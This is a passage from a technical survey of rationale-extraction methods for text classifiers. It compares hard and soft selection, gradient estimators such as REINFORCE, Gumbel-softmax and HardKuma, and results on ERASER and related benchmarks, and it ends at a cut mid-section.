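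DeYoung and colleagues also used different word representations across datasets, with BERT for four and GloVe for BoolQ, Evidence Inference and FEVER. GloVe is an older set of embeddings that gives a word the same numbers in every context. It may have contributed to the unexplained zeros on those three datasets, but it can't account for the collapse on MultiRC and CoS-E, where the system used BERT.

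BERT was also at a disadvantage in both studies because the researchers trained only its top two layers and froze the rest. Jain and colleagues suggest that blanking out words, as the Bastings system does, may disrupt a transformer, especially when its lower layers can't adapt. FRESH avoids this problem because its predictor receives the extract as an ordinary short text.

Neither study tuned every system equally. DeYoung and colleagues used one length penalty, 0.01, for all seven datasets, although the share of text in the gold rationales varies from 1.3% to 27.3%. Jain and colleagues searched for good penalties for the 2016 system. They replaced the Bastings system's networks with BERT but kept the initial settings from its original code. They considered a search unnecessary because that system adjusts its penalties automatically during training.

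They also cut every rationale to the required length at test time, because the two older systems often selected all of the text or none of it. The comparison may still have been unfair, because a predictor trained on nearly complete texts would now receive only 20% of the words, whereas FRESH's predictor had trained on extracts of that length.

The two studies aren't independent, either. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace co-wrote both, and the implementations share many settings. In the second study, they compared older systems with their own.

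### Why the agreement scores don't compare

ERASER scored hard selectors on token F1 and soft models on the area under the precision-recall curve. These scores aren't directly comparable, and the two metrics can rank the same models differently. *Disagreeing Rationales* applied one training method to hate speech detection with two kinds of human rationales. The first version scored slightly higher than the second on token F1 (0.534 against 0.504) but much lower on the area under the curve (0.239 against 0.745).

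ERASER's soft scores can overstate how well soft selection works on very long documents. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, where the hard selector scored zero, attention had areas of 0.506 and 0.525. But on Evidence Inference, gradients from the same classifier scored 0.016, close to the 0.014 for random scores, and removing the words with the most attention hardly changed the classifier's predictions.

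Ties may explain this. If attention gives every word in an article nearly the same weight, the precision-recall curve has only two points, precision 1 at recall 0 and precision 0.014 at recall 1. The area under the straight line between them is (1 + 0.014) / 2 = 0.507, almost exactly the reported score. If ties are the explanation, the attention weights carried no information about where the evidence was.

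Brinner and Zarrieß made a fairer comparison in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* by scoring both approaches on the same measures. They rebuilt the 2016 system with BERT and ranked words by the selector's probabilities. They tested it on film reviews and on INAS, which contains 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, labelled with the hypotheses each paper addresses. The token F1 scores in this table come from selecting as many words in each text as the annotators had marked.

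| Method | Film reviews: area | Film reviews: token F1 | INAS: area | INAS: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.220 | 0.222 |
| 2016 system, rebuilt | 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.272 | 0.270 |
| LIME | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.376 | 0.371 | 0.315 | 0.318 |
| Mask optimisation | 0.428 | 0.423 | 0.366 | 0.351 |
| Network trained to imitate mask optimisation | 0.565 | 0.534 | 0.431 | 0.402 |
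| Their new self-training model | 0.567 | 0.544 | 0.445 | 0.416 |
| Model trained on gold rationales | 0.670 | 0.626 | 0.557 | 0.509 |

On film reviews, the hard selector clearly beat LIME, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) and mask optimisation, and came fairly close to the best methods. On INAS, it only equalled LIME. Some INAS abstracts address several hypotheses, and the hard selector, a 2016 system, produces one rationale for the whole text, while most of the soft methods can produce one for each hypothesis. So the better approach depends on the task, and hard selection can work well without rationale labels in training.

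However, after each pass through the training data, the researchers measured agreement with gold rationales on validation texts and used it, together with classification performance, to decide which version of each model to keep. This probably helps an unstable selector more than a stable scoring method, because they can keep a good version from before a collapse. A user without any annotations couldn't choose a version this way. The comparison also leaves out attention, the soft method that works best in FRESH on several datasets.

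### How many annotations change the picture

Jain and colleagues trained FRESH and the 2016 system with annotated rationales for 0, 20, 50 and 100% of the training texts. On Evidence Inference, the annotations considerably improved the 2016 system's classification, although its results still varied a lot between random seeds. On MultiRC, the annotations had no effect. FRESH gained only a little on Evidence Inference, perhaps because it already did well without annotations.

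In ERASER, by contrast, gold rationales did not help the same system on Evidence Inference. The main reason is probably that Jain and colleagues used only the abstracts, which average about 350 tokens with 10% marked as evidence, while ERASER used full articles with 1.3% marked. Shortening long documents before annotating them may therefore help.

The experiment can't show how few annotations would be enough. Even the 20% level means about 1,160 annotated abstracts for Evidence Inference and 4,800 examples for MultiRC.

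*What to Learn, and How* at first seems more encouraging about training without annotated rationales. It rebuilds the 2016 system with BERT and smoother sampling, and trains the predictor on full texts before training it jointly with the selector. The paper reports that this initial training reduced the risk of collapse. It then compares versions with and without annotated rationales on three of the ERASER datasets.

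| Dataset | Full-text accuracy | Accuracy, no rationale labels | Accuracy, with rationale labels | Rationale F1, no rationale labels | Rationale F1, with rationale labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 67.2 | 67.0 | 22.2 | 46.5 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 88.3 | 90.7 | 22.6 | 68.4 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 40.6 | 58.7 |

On MultiRC, this version scored 46.5 with rationale labels, close to ERASER's 45.6 on the same scale. Without the labels, it scored 22.2 and ERASER's version scored zero. The zeros on MultiRC and FEVER therefore reflect how DeYoung and colleagues trained the system, and better training can prevent them.

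Preventing collapse isn't the same as finding the evidence, though. Without rationale labels, the precision of the selected words was 18.5% on MultiRC, 20.5% on FEVER and 28.2% on e-SNLI. Random selection would have a precision equal to the gold share of the text, which in ERASER's training sets is 17.4%, 20.0% and 27.3%. The selector was doing little better than chance. (The average lengths in *What to Learn, and How* imply a gold share of only 13% for FEVER, which would give the selector a modest lead there.)

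In one MultiRC example, a passage says that Susan called all five of her friends to invite them to a party, and the system has to judge whether "5" correctly answers how many people she called. The unsupervised selector didn't select the text that gives the number of friends, and the predictor wrongly rejected the answer. The same predictor got it right when given the human rationale.

Gold rationales doubled or tripled rationale F1 on MultiRC and FEVER, but accuracy changed by less than three points in either direction, much as in ERASER. A different design raised MultiRC accuracy to 71.2%. It rewards the selector more for finding gold words, works with whole sentences, and tags unselected words as unimportant instead of hiding them. Tagging gives up the guarantee of hard selection, because the predictor can read every word. The study's most accurate model on all three datasets used these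 tags.

### About 100 annotated texts

Far fewer annotations can help when a system classifies first and selects evidence afterwards. In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, a BERT classifier is trained on all the document labels, while a second component is trained to mark evidence using the few texts that have annotated rationales. The two share BERT's internal representations. The second component also takes the class into account, so "brilliant" is more likely to count as evidence in a positive review than in a negative one.

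The researchers used 25,000 labelled film reviews and another 1,200 with marked evidence. For propaganda detection in news, about 5% of 10,800 training sentences had marked evidence. These are the token F1 scores for the selected evidence:

| Method | Marked evidence in training | Film reviews | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention | none | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Attention trained to match the evidence | about 5% of texts | 43.1 | 34.2 |
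| Evidence component alone | about 5% of texts | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Classifier and evidence component together | about 5% of texts | 46.3 | 41.2 |

A small amount of annotation raised F1 by 14 to 19 points over attention alone. The attention baseline also relied on some annotation, because the researchers used annotated development data to set the length of its rationales. (A hard selector that picks whole sentences gained less on film reviews, rising from 12.3 to 18.1 with a quarter of the rationale labels.) Classification accuracy on film reviews stayed at about 93% throughout.

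The researchers then reduced the number of annotated texts. On film reviews, the combined system did better than both kinds of attention when it had more than about 100 annotated reviews. With fewer, trained attention worked best because it adds no new parameters to learn from so few examples. ERASER's annotators needed five minutes per film review, so annotating 100 would take a little over eight hours and cost about $70 at their hourly rate of $8.50. Many projects that describe their data as unannotated could afford this.

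The result doesn't transfer directly to hard selectors, because the classifier here reads the full text and nothing guarantees that it used the marked evidence. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* distinguishes evidence from explanation. In "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", the word "horror" helps to predict a negative review, since horror films tend to get lower ratings, but no annotator would mark it as a reason. Training a selector only on document labels rewards it for choosing that word. Some of the low agreement scores may therefore come from selectors that correctly found predictive words, and more training on document labels wouldn't fix that.

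### Rationale labels from language models

Large language models can now supply annotations that people would otherwise have to write. In *Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales*, Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) used a language model to extract rationales from social media posts, and trained a hate speech classifier with them. They report that the classifier kept its detection performance surprisingly well.

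*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) reports figures on the quality of such labels. People marked rationales for 30 sentences from SST-2, a sentiment dataset, and 30 from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Mihaila used these rationales to refine instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, which then annotated about 6,000 sentences from SST-2 and 2,400 from CoLA. Mihaila filtered out every sentence that the model had misclassified.

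On validation data, the machine-generated rationales for SST-2 had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77, measured against human rationales. Those for CoLA had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.92, presumably because a grammatical error is usually in one identifiable place. Cheaper models did worse on CoLA, where GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 0.37. Newer models would probably do better than all of these.

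Mihaila used the labels to train a small network that turns BERT's attention patterns into a score for each word. The most informative test was on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset with human rationales, because the network had learned only from the machine-written labels for the other two datasets. It reached a token F1 of 0.473, compared with 0.396 for the best of 12 existing scoring methods and 0.293 for random selection. So a model can learn something about human rationales from machine-written ones, even when those were written for a different task.

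Part of this lead probably comes from the cut-off. The network learned where to separate important words from unimportant ones, while the other methods selected the nine highest-scoring words in every post. Some gradient-based methods did slightly better than the network on a measure that depends only on ranking. Human annotations also contributed to the lead, because Mihaila had used HateXplain's rationales to choose the language model and improve the instructions.

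The results on CoLA are less convincing. Random selection scored 0.387, above all 12 existing methods, and the network scored 0.468, with a margin of error of 0.079. *LIME-LLM* (2026) describes the same annotation procedure in almost the same words, so it isn't independent support for the labels.

A language model can also select the rationale directly. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* reports a test of this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, which received either two annotated examples or further training on document labels. The researchers didn't limit the length of its rationales, because language models are bad at counting, so its results are difficult to compare with those of a hard selector whose rationales have a fixed length.

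Mihaila's network is a soft scorer, so its results don't show whether machine-written labels would stop a hard selector from collapsing. *What to Learn, and How* gives some reason for optimism. When it removed marked words from the human rationales for MultiRC, a predictor still did better with the rationale than with the full text until about 40% of those words were gone. Adding irrelevant words did much less harm. Claude's SST-2 labels err in this less harmful way, including many extra words but missing only 23% of the words that people marked.

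## Whether smoother gradients repair hard selection

It is partly right to blame hard selection's failures on REINFORCE, the noisy method that Lei and colleagues used to estimate gradients, rather than on yes-or-no masks. Researchers have since developed several smoother methods that don't need gold rationales in training, and the best of them train much more reliably. But a smoother gradient isn't enough by itself. In a broad comparison from 2021, the most popular replacement did worse than REINFORCE on four of five datasets, and the methods that agreed best with human rationales also controlled the rationale's length.

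### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

A yes-or-no draw has no gradient, so REINFORCE has to work around it. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the draw with one that can take any value between 0 and 1. Dai and Goebel call this a standard component of hard selectors, and *MIL-BERT* (2026) describes it as the successor to REINFORCE.

Suppose the selector keeps a word with probability p. The method draws two random numbers, g₁ for keeping the word and g₀ for dropping it. Each equals −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The word's mask value is then

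y = exp((log p + g₁)/τ) / [exp((log p + g₁)/τ) + exp((log(1 − p) + g₀)/τ)]

The total for keeping, log p + g₁, is the larger of the two with probability exactly p, so the draw is still a weighted coin flip. The temperature τ controls how close y comes to 0 or 1. Because y changes smoothly with p, the predictor's gradient can pass through y to the selector.

For example, let p be 0.6 for "superb", and suppose the two values of u are 0.5 and 0.3. Then g₁ = 0.37 and g₀ = −0.19. The total for keeping is log 0.6 + 0.37 = −0.14 and the total for dropping is log 0.4 − 0.19 = −1.10, so keeping wins by 0.96. The same draw gives different mask values at different temperatures:

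| Temperature τ | Mask value y | Change in y per unit change in p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.003 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the mask is almost hard, but the slope is nearly zero. If the two totals had been equal, the slope would have been 10.4. A low temperature therefore restores much of the noise, because most draws give almost no gradient and a few give a very large one. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

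In one test of Gumbel-softmax, a network with layers of 200 binary units had to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from an image of the top half. Its error was 72.0 when trained with REINFORCE and 58.5 with Gumbel-softmax.

In its basic form, the method uses soft masks in training and hard ones at test time. The predictor trains on the embedding of "superb" scaled to 72%, but at test time it receives either the full embedding or nothing. In training, a word with a mask value of 0.05 also still reaches the predictor, which can learn to amplify its small embedding. The training loss can then be low because of words that the final mask removes.

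### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator uses a hard mask to compute the prediction and a soft one to compute the gradient. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Combined with a Gumbel-softmax sample y, it works like this:

forwards: m = 1 if y > 0.5, otherwise m = 0

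backwards: treat ∂m/∂y as 1

In the example, the predictor receives "superb" at full weight, while the selector is updated using the gradient of the 0.72 sample. The predictor therefore receives only hard masks, in training and at test time. The mismatch is now in the gradient, which is computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

In the earlier two-word example, keeping "superb" lowered the loss by 0.7 when the selector dropped "thin" and by 0.9 when it kept "thin", so the true gradient was −0.8. Suppose the loss changes linearly as a word's mask value rises from 0 to 1. The simplest straight-through estimator, which treats the mask as if it were the probability itself, then gives either −0.7 or −0.9 on each draw. The average is still −0.8, the sign is always right, and the standard deviation falls from 1.88 with REINFORCE to 0.1. The estimates are less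 noisy because they use the effect of each word, whereas REINFORCE uses only the loss for the whole mask.

Real predictors respond nonlinearly. If the predictor is already confident with "superb" at half strength, the slope at full strength is close to zero, so the selector gets little signal to keep the word even though dropping it would hurt the prediction. The 2013 paper calls the estimator "clearly a biased estimator" and guarantees the right sign only for a single layer of units. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026), which applies the estimator in another field, reports that it works well in practice despite the potential bias.

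Results from the digit images are mixed. When the task was to complete a digit, Jang and colleagues found an error of 59.3 with straight-through gradients, close to the 58.5 with soft masks. When a network compressed and reconstructed whole digits, the errors were 111.5 with straight-through gradients, 105.0 with soft masks and 112.2 with REINFORCE. Soft masks did best on both tasks even though the researchers converted them to 0 or 1 for testing, so removing the mismatch between training and testing isn't always worth the bias that straight-through gradients introduce.

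The estimator also works without random draws. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, the gradient bypasses the cut-off and goes to the paragraph scores. The system uses the same cut-off in training and at test time, so the classifier always receives the same kind of mask.

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, used both straight-through and Gumbel selection to choose small tiles from microscope images of tissue. The straight-through version keeps exactly K tiles in training, as the evaluation does, while the Gumbel version only reduces the weight of the others. The researchers had to keep the classifier fixed, because training it together with the selector lowered its validation score by more than 15 points within two passes through the data. Better gradients may not stop a selector and predictor from getting stuck on a poor choice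 together.

### HardKuma: exact zeros with a usable gradient

Bastings and colleagues wanted masks that could be exactly 0 or 1 without a biased gradient. Their method, HardKuma, starts from a continuous random value, stretches its range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and clips whatever falls outside. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, that set the shape of the distribution. The system draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

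k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = l + (r − l) × k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

The first line draws from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which gives the method its name. The second stretches the value to the range from l to r, and the third clips it. With a = b = 0.5, l = −0.1 and r = 1.1, three values of u give these results:

| u | k | Stretched value t | Mask value z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
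| 0.3 | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

With these settings, the mask value is exactly 0 with probability 15.7%, exactly 1 with probability 20.6%, and otherwise between the two. Values in between have a nonzero gradient, so the selector can learn from them directly.

The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula:

P(z = 0) = 1 − (1 − c^a)^b, where c = −l / (r − l)

The expected number of selected words is therefore the sum of 1 − P(z = 0) over all the words, which the system can compute without sampling. Training adds this term to the loss:

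λ × (expected share of words selected − target share)

The system raises λ while the selector keeps too many words and lowers it when the selector keeps too few. The user chooses a target share of words to keep instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. Bastings and colleagues tried the same control on the REINFORCE version, but training became unstable and the selector sometimes kept every word.

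HardKuma uses both hard and fractional values in training. At test time, it checks whether 0, 1 or a value in between is most likely for each word. If a value in between is most likely, it uses the average of the original distribution, which is 0.53 in the example. Training and testing therefore differ little apart from the loss of randomness. But the final mask isn't always hard, and the predictor is guaranteed to ignore a word only if its value is exactly 0.

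On the beer reviews, HardKuma's precision was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate. The researchers' reimplementation of the REINFORCE version scored 3.3, 1.7 and 9.3 points lower with the same share of text. They chose the models by prediction loss on validation data, which a user without gold rationales could also do. On five-class SST, HardKuma reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the text, compared with 42.2% for the REINFORCE version and 47.4% for a classifier that read the full text. These gains support the complaint about REINFORCE, although the automatic length control may account for some of them.

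### The information bottleneck method

The main contribution of *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* is better control of rationale length. Its objective favors rationales that contain as little information about the input, and as much about the label, as possible. The method mostly selects whole sentences, and it trains with Gumbel-softmax because the researchers found REINFORCE unstable.

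The user sets a prior π, the share of sentences they expect a rationale to contain. Training minimises

prediction loss + β × Σ KL(pⱼ, π)

where pⱼ is the probability of selecting sentence j, and β weights the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p, π) = p × log(p/π) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − π))

Suppose π = 0.2. The penalty for a sentence is then 0 at a selection probability of 0.2, 1.15 at 0.9, and 1.61 at 1. It is 0.22 at a probability of 0, so an empty rationale is penalized, whereas an ordinary length penalty would add nothing for it. The penalty is lowest when every sentence has a probability of 0.2, and the selector departs from that only if doing so improves the prediction enough to outweigh the added penalty.

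This kept rationales close to the intended length. On MultiRC, with a target of 25%, rationales averaged 26%, compared with 11% under a more ordinary penalty that applies only above the target. On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, the averages were 22% and 4%, respectively.

The table shows results on five ERASER datasets from 2020, all with BERT. "Length penalty" is the ordinary penalty just described, and the scores for the whole text are what keeping every sentence would achieve.

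| Dataset | Classification, full text | Classification, bottleneck | Classification, with 25% gold | Token F1, whole text | Token F1, length penalty | Token F1, bottleneck | Token F1, with 25% gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 84.7 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Movie Reviews | 91.0 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
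| BoolQ | 65.6 | 65.2 | 63.4 | 11.8 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The bottleneck method beat the length penalty on all five datasets, by 1.1 to 4.7 points in token F1 and by 0.4 to 2.2 points in classification. It also avoided the complete collapse that DeYoung and colleagues saw with the 2016 system. But when trained without gold rationales, it clearly beat keeping the whole text on only one dataset, FEVER, and did worse than keeping the whole text on MultiRC and film reviews.

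Even these results relied on some annotation, because the researchers chose settings by how well the rationales matched human ones on development data. Training also still differs from final use, because the predictor trains on soft masks, while the final system keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring sentences.

The researchers also trained the system with gold rationales for 25% of the training examples, replacing the KL penalty with a loss that rewards agreement with them. They report that this closes the gap to the full-text model on most datasets. In their table, the gap falls to 0.7 points on FEVER and 0.4 on MultiRC, but it is still more than 5 points on film reviews and Evidence Inference. On BoolQ, the gold rationales lowered the classification score. Annotating 25% of the training set is also a lot of work, since it means about 24,500 examples for FEVER and 6,000 for MultiRC.

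### Sparse attention and SPECTRA

Another way to avoid noisy gradients is to stop drawing masks at random. Ordinary attention gives every word some weight, but a variant called sparsemax can give a word exactly zero. It subtracts the same threshold t from every score and sets negative results to zero:

aᵢ = max(0, sᵢ − t), with t chosen so that the weights add up to 1

Suppose "superb", "acting" and "film" have scores of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.4. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold, here 0.8, from each score and sets negative results to zero, so the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Ordinary attention would give 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. With sparsemax, the predictor doesn't receive "film", and the gradient is exact. The nonzero weights are still soft, but they are computed the same way in training and at test time, so there is no mismatch.

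The drawback is that sparsemax has no setting for the rationale's length. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, added one. Their system finds the mask that maximises

Σ sᵢzᵢ + r × Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ × Σ zᵢ²

where every zᵢ is between 0 and 1, and their sum can't exceed a budget B. The first term favours words with high scores, and the second favours neighbouring words. The last term makes the solution change smoothly with the scores, so training can use an exact gradient.

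With a budget of two words and r = 0, the three scores in the example give a mask of 1, 0.85 and 0.15. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 changes the mask to 1, 1 and 0. Guerreiro and Martins used temperatures between 0.05 and 0.2 in training and 0.001 at test time. There is therefore a small mismatch between training, where the predictor's masks can contain fractions, and testing, where they are nearly hard.

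### Random and deterministic selection compared

Guerreiro and Martins compared these methods using small recurrent networks trained without rationale labels. The table shows the average of five runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax systems tended to select everything or nothing, so the researchers limited those systems' rationales to a fixed number of top-scoring words at test time.

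| Method | SST: classification F1 | Hotels: classification F1 | Beer: rationale F1 | Hotels: rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.83 (0.82–0.83) | 0.87 (0.86–0.88) | – | – |
| REINFORCE | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) | 0.16 (0.12–0.30) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) | 0.36 (0.27–0.48) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
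| Sparsemax | 0.82 (0.81–0.83) | 0.89 (0.87–0.92) | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 0.17 (0.07–0.31) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |

Gumbel-softmax predicted better than REINFORCE only on the hotel reviews. It did worse on SST, beer ratings, IMDB (0.74 against 0.84) and AG News (0.78 against 0.92), which suggests that REINFORCE was not the whole problem. A plausible reason is the mismatch between the soft masks the predictor trained on and the few whole words it then received.

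Gumbel-softmax improved agreement with human rationales, but the cut-off rule also affected it. On beer reviews, selecting a contiguous span instead of separate words raised rationale F1 from 0.19 to 0.35 with REINFORCE. Switching from REINFORCE to Gumbel-softmax while still selecting separate words raised F1 only to 0.27.

HardKuma did much better in Guerreiro and Martins's experiments than in the 2020 rerun by Jain and colleagues. They tuned it carefully and found that using its own test-time rule instead of a fixed length was critical. It was still unreliable on beer reviews, where rationale F1 ranged from 0 to 0.90 because some runs selected nothing. A user without gold rationales could discard the empty runs but would have no direct way to identify the run that scored 0.90.

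SPECTRA was the steadiest method overall and had the best average on beer rationales, although HardKuma clearly beat it on hotel rationales. SPECTRA was also slower, taking 600 seconds for one pass through the IMDB training data, compared with 120 for REINFORCE, HardKuma and sparsemax.

The advantage of deterministic selection didn't carry over to larger networks. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, rebuilt SPECTRA and the bottleneck method with BERT and compared them on five datasets, including the question-answering dataset SQuAD. These are the scores on unaltered text, with accuracy for every dataset except SQuAD, which uses F1:

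| Dataset | Full text | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 | 87.8 | 84.0 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SQuAD | 87.2 | 77.1 | 65.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 | 93.8 | 95.4 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

SPECTRA was slightly ahead on the two review datasets, where it selected words, and behind on the other three, where it selected sentences. The bottleneck method's rationales also agreed better with the reference rationales on FEVER (36.9 against 26.9), SQuAD (86.2 against 67.1) and hotel reviews (23.5 against 19.5). So random draws can work well when the gradient is smooth and the rationale length is controlled.

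Someone without annotations can vary SPECTRA's budget to look for a suitable rationale length. In single runs on SST, Guerreiro and Martins found a classification F1 of 0.578 with 2% of the text, 0.726 with 5%, 0.799 with 10% and 0.803 with 20%, so there was little reason to go beyond 10%. On IMDB, 2% gave the same score as 20% (0.891), so the classification score alone isn't enough to tell whether such a short rationale is complete.

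### Distilling rationales from a stronger selector

In January 2026, Dai and Goebel published a method that gives a weak selector more to learn from than the document label. They first train a large hard-selection model, the teacher, on document labels. A smaller model, the student, then learns from the same labels and also from the teacher's selections and predictions:

loss = α × own loss + (1 − α) × [λ × Σ KL(teacher's selection, student's selection) + τ² × KL(teacher's prediction, student's prediction)]

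The student's own loss covers its prediction and the length of its rationale. A weighted sum added to this loss compares the teacher's and student's soft selection values for each token, so the student gets a target for every token. If the teacher gives "superb" 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, that token adds 0.37 to the sum before weighting.

Both models use straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The temperature falls from 5 to 0.1, passing 0.71 halfway through training, so the student first learns the teacher's rough preferences and later its nearly hard choices. During training, the predictor receives hard masks, while the gradient and the comparison with the teacher use soft ones. The predictor also receives hard masks at test time, so the remaining mismatch is in the gradient.

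Dai and Goebel tested the method on IMDB reviews shortened to 256 tokens, with rationales of about 10% of the text. The figures are accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Full text | Hard selection | Hard selection with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (teacher) | 0.914 | 0.912 | – |
| BERT Small | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.906 |
| BERT Mini | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.892 |

BERT Base lost only 0.2 points when predicting from about 26 tokens, and its scores hardly varied between runs, so a hard selector can be accurate and stable on this dataset without annotated rationales. The method matters more for weaker models. With a teacher, both students beat classifiers of the same size that read the full text. But those classifiers had no teacher, so some of the gain may come from learning the teacher's predictions rather than its rationales.

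Selection was harder for small models on images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 0.968 to 0.797 when it could use only 15% of each image. With a teacher, its accuracy rose to 0.936 and the standard deviation across runs fell from 0.054 to 0.003.

Dai and Goebel judged rationales by prediction accuracy and didn't measure agreement with human rationales. They argue that a faithful rationale should show what the model learned, even if it learned a bias. They also acknowledge that a selector can pass hidden signals to its predictor, and suggest that learning from a validated teacher makes this harder. But the teacher learned from document labels alone, so if it relies on misleading words, the student will tend to rely on them too.

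## How selector and predictor lock each other into a poor choice

Smoother gradients can't repair every failure of hard selection, because the training objective itself can favor a poor selection. The predictor learns only from the words it receives, so it gets good at using whatever the selector picks early on. Better words then produce a higher loss because the predictor hasn't been trained on them, and the selector avoids them. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) called this interlocking and proved that soft attention avoids it under certain conditions. This supports using soft scores to train a selector, but not using them as the final explanation.

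### Two sentences, two stable choices

Suppose every film review has two sentences, and the selector must pick one. "The acting is superb" is strong evidence for the label. "We saw it on opening night" is weak evidence, since fans tend to go early. The predictor can specialise in either kind of sentence. Yu and colleagues give example payoffs for this situation, shown here as losses:

| | Predictor fits the strong sentence | Predictor fits the weak sentence |
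|---|---|---|
| Selector picks the strong sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks the weak sentence | 20 | 2 |

The best outcome is a loss of 1. But suppose training starts with both networks on the weak sentence, at a loss of 2. If only the selector switches, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. Both would have to switch together to reach the lower loss, and gradient training doesn't coordinate their changes that way.

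Game theorists call a state like this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing alone. The state with a loss of 1 is an equilibrium too, since changing only one network would raise the loss to 20 or 10. The equilibrium a system reaches depends on where it starts. An exact gradient wouldn't help, because the loss does rise in every direction near the weak sentence.

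### Why the minima sit at the corners

Let π be the probability that the selector picks the strong sentence. With a predictor that fits the weak sentence, the expected loss is 10π + 2(1 − π) = 2 + 8π. With one that fits the strong sentence, it is π + 20(1 − π) = 20 − 19π. Both are straight lines. If the predictor always adapts fully to the selector, the selector faces the lower of the two:

| π | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
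|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor fits the weak sentence | 2 | 4.67 | 7.33 | 10 |
| Predictor fits the strong sentence | 20 | 13.67 | 7.33 | 1 |
| Lower of the two | 2 | 4.67 | 7.33 | 1 |

The bottom row rises from 2 to 7.33 and then falls to 1. A selector that starts below 2/3 can reduce its loss only by moving towards 0, which means selecting the wrong sentence.

Yu and colleagues prove that the loss has this shape for any number of sentences and any predictor. Let πᵢ be the probability of picking sentence i, θ the predictor's parameters, and ℓᵢ(θ) the loss when the predictor reads sentence i.

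1. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is L(π, θ) = Σ πᵢℓᵢ(θ), which is linear in the probabilities.
2. Let L*(π) be the loss once the predictor has adapted, so that L*(π) is the minimum of L(π, θ) over all θ.
3. Mix two selection policies, π¹ and π², in proportions β and 1 − β, and let θ be the best predictor for the mixture. Because the loss is linear, L*(mixture) = β L(π¹, θ) + (1 − β) L(π², θ).
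4. This predictor can't do better on π¹ than a predictor trained for π¹ alone, and the same goes for π². So L*(mixture) ≥ β L*(π¹) + (1 − β) L*(π²).

The last line is the definition of a concave function, whose graph never falls below the straight line between two of its points. A mixture of two policies therefore never has a lower loss than the better of the two, so some corner, where the selector picks one sentence with certainty, always attains the lowest loss. Other corners can be local minima, as π = 0 is in the table.

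Concavity makes traps possible but doesn't guarantee them. If the predictor could use both sentences perfectly, its loss would be 1 on the strong one and 2 on the weak one. The loss would then fall in a straight line from 2 to 1 as the selector moved from the weak sentence to the strong one. That line is still concave but has no trap. The trap comes from the predictor's specialisation, which is why many of the later remedies try to keep the predictor able to use text that the selector isn't currently choosing.

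### When soft attention avoids the trap

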